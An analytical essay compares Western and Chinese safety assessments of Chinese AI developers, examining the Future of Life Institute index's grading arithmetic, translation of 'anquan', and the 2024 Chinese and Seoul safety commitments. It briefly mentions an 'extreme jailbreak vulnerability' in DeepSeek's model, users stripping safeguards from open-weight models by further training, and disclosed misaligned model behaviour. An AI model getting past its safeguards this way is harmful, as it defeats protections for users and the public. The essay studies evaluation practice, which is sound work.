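# Assessing the safety practice of Chinese AI developers: Western and Chinese evaluations compared

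## The developers, their evaluators and three explanations of a low grade

Organisations in the United States, Europe and China assess how developers of large AI models handle the risks of their products. Some publish letter grades, and Chinese companies have received poor ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus and DeepSeek an F. The meaning of a grade depends on which questions the graders asked, where they looked for answers and whose standards they applied.

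### The developers

DeepSeek became widely known outside China in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 shook financial markets. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that within weeks DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had been invited to meet both the premier and the president.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, builds the GLM models. In early 2025 it ranked third in China's market for language models sold to businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In June 2026 its GLM-5.2 drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools), according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026). Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, builds the Qwen models. Their wide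 adoption put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press).

Four other companies come up often. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 16 July 2026, and within a day it topped a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, helped draft the national standard on generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as did DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Tencent, which runs WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models. ByteDance developed TikTok, and one of its subsidiaries signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

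Most of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Red Lines* (2026), lists seven leading Chinese developers that do this: Baidu and all the companies above except ByteDance. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The Next Web points out in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a developer can no longer enforce any guardrail once a user has downloaded the weights. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, and users can weaken these with further training.

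### Grading companies and testing models

A practice assessment, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, judges what a company does and publishes about safety. For the 2026 edition, FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from model documentation, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether the company has published a whistleblowing policy. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades to score each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall grade.

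A model test measures what dangerous things a model can do or how it responds to harmful requests. One ongoing example is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 Chinese and Western developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Testers need access to the model but not the company's cooperation, so a firm that publishes nothing and ignores every survey still gets a result. However, the result cannot show whether anyone at the company would have stopped the release if the score had been bad.

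FLI's index is mostly the first kind of assessment, with some of the second. Four of its 37 indicators, all in the Current Harms domain, are benchmark suites that measure model behaviour. Alibaba Cloud earned a C-minus in that domain and an F in Risk Assessment, and its overall grade averages these with its grades in the other domains.

Much of the grading concerns frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or loss of human control. Evaluators differ in what they cover. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) included narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as a bioengineering model, but left out lethal autonomous weapons to keep to non-military risks. FLI has a separate indicator for military use.

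A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for one of these risks. The tester might check whether a model can advise someone on making a dangerous chemical, or whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort the tester puts into drawing out the capability, because a model that fails under a plain prompt may succeed with better prompting, tools or repeated attempts. Developers often run these evaluations on their own models, so the same test can be relevant to both kinds of assessment. The score describes the model, while FLI grades the developer's practice, such as whether it ran the test at all, how much effort it put into elicitation and whether an outsider checked the work.

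A safety framework ties the evaluations to decisions. It is a company's published plan stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds a result becomes alarming, and what the company does when a model reaches one. A plan might state, for instance, that if a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the company will hold back the release until it has added safeguards and tested them. FLI's experts look at four parts of such a plan:

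- how the company identifies risks;
- whether it turns them into measurable thresholds;
- which mitigations follow;
- who inside the company owns the decision.

At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. FLI found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

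### The evaluators

FLI is an independent non-profit that campaigns and works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially from AI. When the July index came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). In its short summary of the index, FLI says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. Outside experts assign the grades, which is some protection against bias, but FLI chooses the indicators. Under one of them, a company gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

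SaferAI is a non-profit research organisation that rates companies' published safety frameworks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes an index of developers' transparency and maintains two of the benchmarks in FLI's Current Harms domain. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the US Commerce Department and tests models. The evaluators' work overlaps. FLI took its safety framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, though FLI's own panel did the scoring. If FLI and SaferAI both give a company's framework a low grade, that is therefore closer to one finding than two.

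On the Chinese side, Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research institute, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and tester under the industry ministry. It also leads the AI Industry Alliance, which issued the December 2024 pledge, so it tests models from companies it also organises. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute whose director, Zhou Bowen, has publicly argued for shifting AI research towards safety, as Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. CAICT and the laboratory test for both frontier risks and output the government dislikes, but Singer and colleagues caution that the quality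 and nature of tests by such Chinese institutions are sometimes unclear.

Western and Chinese evaluators share some people and methods. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, sat on FLI's panel of seven. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, also names him as one of the leaders of China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory used evaluation software from the British government's institute for a joint analysis of frontier risks that it published with Concordia AI in 2025.

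### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's 2024 report defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of an AI system, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the system itself against attack. In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers content security, the control of politically sensitive material. Sheehan therefore writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

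Translators render the same Chinese word as either "security" or "safety". The 2025 national standard's own English title uses "security", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety", reasoning that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard lists 31 risks that generated content must avoid, and the China Media Project points out that violations of "core socialist values" come first. A reader who knows only the Georgetown version could think the standard is closer to a Western safety framework than it is.

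This can distort a grade in either direction. An evaluator who searches for "AI safety" in English may miss a Chinese document about dangerous capabilities because its translator wrote "security". An evaluator who accepts every *anquan* document as safety work will give credit for data protection and censorship in a category meant for biological weapons risks. The second risk deserves attention because Concordia AI's 2024 report found that several Chinese industry associations had set up groups on AI *anquan*, but that their main concern was content and data.

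Context usually makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and commentators disagreed about what it meant. Sheehan noted that the phrase appeared in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though exactly which ones remained unclear.

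### Three explanations of a low grade

The simplest explanation is poor practice, meaning that the company does not do the safety work. A broken promise is evidence of this. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge made in Seoul in 2024, had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. A company's admission that nobody there tests for a given danger would be stronger evidence. A model that readily gives dangerous help where comparable models refuse is also evidence of poor practice, although open weights make some safeguards hard to keep in place. Evidence against poor practice would include a dated test report, a named team with the power to delay a release, or an outside tester's confirmation that it examined the model before launch. A reassuring result in a model test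 counts for less, because a model with weak capabilities can pose little danger even if nobody has worked on its safety.

Another possible explanation is that the company does the work but the grader cannot see the evidence. FLI concedes, in its account of the index's limits, that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor implementation because companies control what they disclose. Some of the evidence may be public but in Chinese, in places where an English-speaking researcher does not look. Finding a Chinese technical report that describes an evaluation the grader had marked absent would strongly support this explanation, and a thorough search that found nothing would count against it. Other work may exist only inside the company or in a regulator's files, and no outsider can rule that out. The explanation therefore needs some positive evidence, such as a tester's statement that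 it examined the model or a later publication about earlier work, because silence is equally consistent with poor practice. An unanswered survey is also ambiguous, but it weakens the company's case because answering would have been an easy way to supply the evidence.

Another explanation for a low grade is mismatched norms, where the problem is the criterion itself. FLI's index gives credit for reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process and for signing the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. A company in Hangzhou has less reason to do either than one in Paris, and its abstention is weak evidence about whether it tests its models for help with biological weapons. Supporting this explanation requires showing that the criterion measures participation in a Western institution with little bearing on risk, or that a Chinese rule provides the same protection in another way. An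 assessment of political content does not replace a test of cyber abilities, even if both are called *anquan* (safety or security) assessments.

The explanation is weaker where the company promised to meet the criterion, or where Chinese institutions apply it themselves. Chinese institutions have begun to do so for frontier risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a risk management framework, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in a Chinese standards roadmap about abuse of open models and loss of control. FLI also gave failing grades to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which is evidence against attributing the Chinese grades to geography alone.

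All three explanations can hold for one company, and even for one criterion. FLI found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The companies may have no such channel, or they may have one under an internal rule they never published. The expectation of a public policy document may also reflect American and European habits, which FLI describes as an emphasis on voluntary self-governance and public documentation. How much each explanation accounts for also varies by criterion. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, so it can hardly call a published safety framework a foreign demand, but signing them does not affect whether it should report to a G7 process. Z.ai also answered FLI's survey, so the graders are less likely to have missed relevant work on the questions the survey covered. DeepSeek did not answer, so more of its F could come from what the graders were unable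 to see.

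## Reading the Western grades

The Future of Life Institute has given Chinese companies nine overall grades, none higher than a D, across the four editions of its AI Safety Index. Each grade results from several rounds of selecting, judging and averaging. Some differences between the grades are too large for that process to explain, but it could explain the smaller ones.

### How FLI gets from evidence to a letter

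The July 2026 edition divides its 37 indicators unevenly among the six domains: ten in Information Sharing, nine in Current Harms, six in Risk Assessment, and four each in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability. Existential Safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

For each domain, FLI's staff enter the evidence in a grading sheet with a column for every company. The survey adds information that companies rarely publish, including whistleblowing rules and outside testing. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume that official reports are truthful. A company therefore gets credit for tests it says it ran, but not for tests it ran without reporting them.

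The sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations shows the kind of information the reviewers had. Under biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's column describes adversarial testing of Claude Opus 4.7 by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, plus tests on virology and on evading the screening of DNA orders. The columns for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 contain only "Not Mentioned". For Z.ai's GLM-5, the staff noted that Z.ai had released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations but had given no details of those evaluations.

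A published test score may not count towards a company's Risk Assessment grade. Z.ai's technical report for GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. FLI's staff recorded the score but added that it had nothing to do with risk assessment. In Anthropic's column, they listed the same benchmark as part of the cyber risk evaluation. The difference is defensible, because Anthropic combined its result with other tests and drew a conclusion about risk, whereas Z.ai apparently reported its score as a measure of performance. But it means that the grade depends on what a company does with a test as well as whether it ran one.

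The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026. They can weigh the indicators as they like, so they may interpret the same blank column differently. In Governance & Accountability, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on an F or disagreed.

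FLI converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a D-minus equals 0.7. FLI then averages the numbers, first across reviewers and then across domains.

The six domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on its domain. If a reviewer weighs all the indicators in a domain evenly, each of the four in Safety Frameworks makes up 1/24 of the overall score (about 4.2%), while each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1/60 (about 1.7%). A missing safety framework lowers a company's score far more than a missing signature on an international code, because it affects a whole domain.

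This arithmetic also helps ease a worry about FLI's role as a campaigner. Two of the Information Sharing indicators concern FLI itself. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI issued. With even weights, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on both would add at most 0.14 to an overall score. That would be barely enough to raise Alibaba Cloud from a D-minus to a D, and DeepSeek would still get an F. The survey probably has a larger indirect effect, since the answers also serve as evidence in other domains.

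### Four editions of grades

The Future of Life Institute's first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), graded only one Chinese company, Z.ai, under its old name. The Summer 2025 edition added DeepSeek, and the Winter 2025 edition added Alibaba Cloud. The table compares the three companies' overall grades and scores with those of Anthropic, which ranked first in every edition, and of the two Western companies with failing grades in July 2026.

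| Edition | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D (1.11) | not graded | not graded | C (2.13) | D- (0.75) | not graded |
| Summer 2025 (July) | F (0.62) | not graded | F (0.37) | C+ (2.64) | D (1.23) | not graded |
| Winter 2025 (December) | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) | C+ (2.67) | D (1.17) | not graded |
| Summer 2026 (July) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |

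FLI asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, and by those standards even the best company is mediocre. In July 2026 Z.ai was 1.78 points behind Anthropic, which was itself 1.34 points short of an A. A Chinese company that caught up with Anthropic would still be well short of what the panel considers adequate. According to Axios, the reviewers also faulted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

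Mistral's last place drew an objection that could apply to the Chinese companies too. The company said that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, as do Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and all four are among the bottom five. (The NDTV article swaps two of the ranks: Z.ai came fifth and DeepSeek eighth.)

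The objection has some force for certain indicators. One covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer that releases the weights can do little to stop them. But I don't think the objection excuses an F in Risk Assessment. A developer that cannot recall a model after release has more reason to test it beforehand, and releasing the weights doesn't stop it from publishing the results.

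### What an F contains

The domain grades for July 2026 show where the companies lost their points.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | F | F | F | C+ | D- | F |
| Current Harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | B- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | B- | D | F |
| Existential Safety (4) | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
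| Governance & Accountability (4) | F | D- | F | B | F | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | D | D | D- | B+ | D | D- |
| **Overall score** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **2.66** | **0.65** | **0.33** |

DeepSeek has four Fs and two D-minuses. If an F counts as zero and a D-minus as 0.7, its average is

(0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 6 ≈ 0.23.

The published score is 0.47, twice as high. An F counts as zero on FLI's grade scale, so one of the two numbers appears to be wrong.

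Each published letter stands for a range of scores. In December 2024, Meta's overall score of 0.65 was an F and xAI's 0.75 was a D-minus. A year later, Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus for 0.98, although that score is much closer to a D. FLI evidently rounds scores down to the nearest letter, so an overall F covers every score below 0.7. Domain grades are also rounded down. If three reviewers give a company an F, an F and a D in a domain, the average is 0.33 and the published letter is still an F.

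DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.8. If the domain letters follow the same rule, each D-minus is worth between 0.7 and 1.0, so the two together supply between 1.4 and 2.0 points. The four domains with an F must then supply the remaining 0.8 to 1.4 points, an average of 0.2 to 0.35 each. So at least one reviewer graded at least one of those domains above an F.

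This rule does not quite fit the Summer 2025 edition, in which DeepSeek's domain letters imply a score of at least 0.38 but FLI published 0.37. FLI may have rounded the domain letters differently then. The conclusion for 2026 still holds, because for the four Fs to be true zeros, the two D-minus domains would have had to average 1.4, a D-plus.

An F covers a wider range of scores than any other letter. It spans 0.7 points, while the letters just above it span 0.3 or 0.4. xAI and Mistral both have an F although their scores differ by 0.32 points, while Alibaba Cloud and xAI have different letters although their scores differ by only 0.22. The scores are therefore better for comparing companies, and the letters are only a rough label.

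The scores also have limits, as the comparison between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud shows. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in at least one domain where the letters are the same. The gap is too small to mean anything. Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, one of them changing an F to a D-minus would have moved the overall score by 0.7 / 42, or about 0.017, which is enough to reverse the order.

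Readers also need the reviewers' reasons to interpret the letter grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-minus in Safety Frameworks, although neither has published a framework. According to FLI, companies without one got some credit for signing relevant safety commitments, and these two got a little more because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI did publish a framework, but the reviewers criticised it for having no defined decision-making authority and gave the company a D. A company with a seriously flawed framework can therefore score only one step above a company with none.

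The gap between an F and a D-minus is also small in Risk Assessment. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported results from tests of biological and chemical knowledge and from two cyber benchmarks, and compared them with those of other models. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no data on whether its models can automate AI research, but xAI still earned a D-minus. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek could probably have matched that grade by publishing a few pages of results, which makes their Fs harder to attribute to a lack of resources.

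The grades are less informative about how the three Chinese companies differ. FLI credits Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more about its models' misaligned behaviour, and it lists no strengths for DeepSeek. But it gives all three the same recommendations, word for word: to publish a full framework and governance structure, do proactive safety research instead of deferring to regulation, and set up a whistleblower policy.

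### What moves between editions besides conduct

FLI changed its reviewers, its indicators, the models it examined and the set of companies between assessments, so changes in a company's grades don't necessarily show that its safety practice got better or worse. Z.ai, for example, scored 1.11, 0.62, 1.12 and then 0.88. Its safety work may have declined somewhat, recovered within five months and declined again, but the changes in FLI's assessment may also have affected the scores.

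The biggest jump came between July and December 2025, when DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Z.ai gained 0.50. None of the five Western companies in both editions gained more than 0.32. Part of the improvement seems real. FLI reported that Z.ai had disclosed more about its risk assessments and had let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. It also reported that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had contributed to standards for those risks.

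But the index had also changed. Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng joined the review panel, bringing it from six members to eight, and the grading sheets now included notes on Chinese regulation. FLI also added three indicators for public pledges, including one for the Seoul commitments, which Z.ai had signed.

It also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one associated with the British government's AI institute and one from the technology company Cisco, because they were one-off exercises that could not be repeated for newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The switch may have helped DeepSeek, whose grade for Current Harms rose from a D to a D-plus in December. In July FLI had urged the company to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", meaning that users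 could easily get its model to ignore its safeguards.

DeepSeek's rise cannot be due to a new model, because the December edition assessed R1, which was released well before the July grades. DeepSeek gained most in Risk Assessment, from an F to a D, and in Information Sharing, from an F to a C-minus. Better evidence about an existing model or more generous grading could have produced both changes, and the published grades are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

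The models did change before the July 2026 edition, and this time the scores fell. FLI replaced R1 with V4, Qwen3-Max with Qwen 3.5 Max and GLM-4.6 with GLM-5. In Risk Assessment, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud dropped from a D to an F, and Z.ai dropped from a D-plus to an F. FLI defines this domain as covering a company's current flagship model, so what a company published about an earlier model loses most of its value when a new one comes out. Z.ai's grades in this domain over the four editions are D-plus, F, D-plus and F. Going from a D-plus to zero in one domain lowers the overall score by 0.22, which would account for nearly all of Z.ai's 0.24 decline in July 2026. Its F may be worth more than zero, in which case other domains contributed more.

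I would still count this as a fact about conduct, because each company released a new flagship model and FLI found little or no published risk assessment for it. This is weaker evidence that any company dismantled a testing programme, though a fall from a D-plus to an F seems to suggest that.

The Current Harms domain gained two indicators in July 2026, one for how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one for military use. Z.ai's grade in this domain rose from a D to a C-minus and Alibaba Cloud's from a D-plus to a C-minus. DeepSeek's fell from a D-plus to a D-minus, and FLI points to its poor benchmark results. All three companies have faced US allegations of supporting the Chinese military (Z.ai and Alibaba deny them), but FLI says that the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

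A company's rank depends partly on which other companies are included. Alibaba Cloud ranked last of eight in December 2025 with 0.98 points and sixth of nine in July 2026 with 0.87. Its score fell, but xAI and DeepSeek fell further and Mistral entered the index at the bottom.

Selection also determines which Chinese companies have a grade. FLI chooses developers mainly by their models' position on Arena, a public leaderboard, and includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. For the July 2026 edition it used the leaderboard of 11 April, three months before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. FLI has never graded Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or MiniMax, and the lack of a grade is not evidence of either good or bad safety practice.

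DeepSeek nearly dropped out as well. It had no model in the top ten in April, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 after the cut-off. If a later edition omits DeepSeek, the most likely reason will be its leaderboard ranking.

### Other Western raters

Several other Western projects assess AI developers, but they offer only a limited second opinion on Chinese companies. SaferAI's ratings depend on a published safety framework, which FLI found at only five of the nine companies it assessed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The three Chinese companies have no such framework for SaferAI to rate. Leaving them out of the ranking or scoring them zero would repeat that finding without adding evidence about what they do internally.

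Voluntary reporting creates a similar gap. In September 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an overview of how developers manage risks. It used reports that companies submitted to the G7's Hiroshima process, so it leaves out any company that submitted nothing. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project tracking developers' safety research, also omits some of the companies in FLI's index. FLI used the project's list for its Existential Safety domain and had to add the missing companies' research itself.

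Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. FLI treats it as related work and does not use its scores in the grades, which makes it more independent of FLI than SaferAI's ratings are. But because it measures disclosure, a developer could test carefully and still score badly if it never wrote up the tests, or score well by describing its training data and computing power in detail while saying little about dangerous capabilities.

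The broadest recent count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). FLI grades three of the nine (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) but not ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. SemiAnalysis matched a published safety result to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%) and found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result that clearly belonged to the model.

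This supports FLI's low grades for disclosure and extends the finding to companies outside the index. But the percentage is hard to interpret. The total averages about 95 releases per company, which suggests that it includes many minor variants, each counted the same as a flagship. A company might reasonably test a model family once rather than test every size. The period also goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published dangerous-capability evaluations. China Economic Review gives no equivalent figure for American or European developers, so the 3.6% cannot show how far behind them the Chinese companies are.

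The timing of the results is harder to explain away. Of the 857 releases, 31 had a published safety result, but only nine of those results came out at or before launch. The companies may have had the other 22 results when they decided to release the models, and SemiAnalysis allows that they may have run other tests privately. But anyone who downloaded one of those 22 models on the first day had no published safety result to check, and because the weights were open, the developer could not take the model back if the result was bad.

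## Checking what the companies promised in Seoul and in December 2024

Seven of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count promised to test their models before release when they signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which CAICT drafted and China's AI Industry Alliance issued in December 2024. Three Chinese companies have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The December document omits several things Western graders look for, so a company can keep every promise in it and still get a low grade.

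### The six commitments of December 2024

A database of AI governance documents has an English translation of the full text, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The signatories promise to:

1. set up a safety team under a designated leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout development and deployment, and take appropriate safety measures when they release models openly;
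2. have specialists red-team each model (attack it to find its weaknesses) before a release or update;
3. protect training data against poisoning, encrypt operational data and control access to business secrets and users' information;
4. monitor the hardware and software their AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests and prepare for security incidents;
5. disclose their safety governance measures, their models' capabilities and limitations, and potential risks;
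6. research the safety of frontier applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings with the public.

The promise to red-team comes closest to what FLI grades under Risk Assessment. For large models, the text prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal answers, without testing whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

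The promise to test also doesn't require a company to publish the results. So the lack of published test results that SemiAnalysis found doesn't show that the signatories broke that promise. It is harder to reconcile with the promise on transparency, since most of the releases had no safety disclosure. But some of those releases came before December 2024, and the commitment lets companies disclose risks in a service agreement instead of alongside the model.

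The first 17 signatories include most of China's best-known developers of large models: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai, 01.AI and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine. The other eight are Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security software company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Readers of the English translation could easily miss some of them because it renders legal names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", and MiniMax under the name of its Shanghai company, Xiyu.

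According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), five more companies had signed by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of large models. Moonshot AI and StepFun, the other two companies in SemiAnalysis's count, are not among the 22 signatories.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

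Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents. He concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly, but noted differences in substance. The table combines his comparison with details of the Seoul text from the regulatory news service MLex (2025) and from Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

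| Subject | December 2024 commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Designated leader and specialist team | Organisational structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Testing | Red-teaming by specialists before a release or update | Internal and external red-teaming |
| Risk limits | "Realistic" baselines that each company defines | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
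| Action at the limit | General processes for mitigating risks | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Safety framework | No promise to publish one | Published framework, including when the company might not deploy a model |
| Transparency | Governance measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Public transparency, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or is commercially sensitive |
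| Outside involvement | General acceptance of oversight by stakeholders | Explanation of how governments, civil society and the public take part in risk assessment |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on both | Investment in cyber security and protection against insider threats |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific promise |
| Research | Frontier safety research, shared publicly | Research on the risks of large models |

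The most important difference is in what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous. Seoul signatories promise to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below that level. The December document contains no such promise. Its nearest equivalent is the risk baseline, which in the Chinese wording should fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). A company could choose a maximum rate of prohibited answers as its baseline, and the document would not oblige it to hold back a model that exceeded that rate.

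A signatory that carried out the December commitments in full would have some of what FLI looks for in a safety framework. FLI's reviewers examine four parts of a framework, and the first commitment covers three, risk identification, mitigation and a responsible leader, at least in general terms. The main gap is measurable thresholds. The company would also have to publish its procedures in enough detail for a grader to assess them, which the transparency commitment does not clearly require.

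The Chinese text goes further on data security and infrastructure, and it is the only one of the two with a promise specifically about open-source releases, which is relevant to companies whose models anyone can download. But the word "appropriate" makes that promise so vague that an outsider could hardly show that a particular release had broken it.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and didn't want to appear to overregulate it. If he is right, this would help explain why the drafters left thresholds out. But the omission doesn't show that thresholds are foreign to Chinese practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that when CAICT later asked the signatories how they were carrying out their commitments, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and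 encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks.

### Chinese compliance with Seoul

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others before the summit, according to Singer. MiniMax and 01.AI, a developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee, appeared on the British government's list on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit opened in Paris. All three had also signed the December commitments. As of November 2025, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud had signed the Seoul commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

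The signatories were supposed to present their efforts before the Paris summit. Z.ai had almost nine months to do so. MiniMax and 01.AI had only three days after their names appeared, so we can infer little from their missing that date. But in October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The article does not assess the companies individually or explain which documents its authors checked, so it is weak evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI, which FLI has never graded.

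The evidence on Z.ai is contradictory. FLI's November 2025 indicator lists Z.ai's safety framework as published and its implementation as "in progress". That could be consistent with AI Frontiers, because a company can publish a framework without fulfilling everything it promised in Seoul. But it conflicts with FLI's July 2026 index, which found no published framework.

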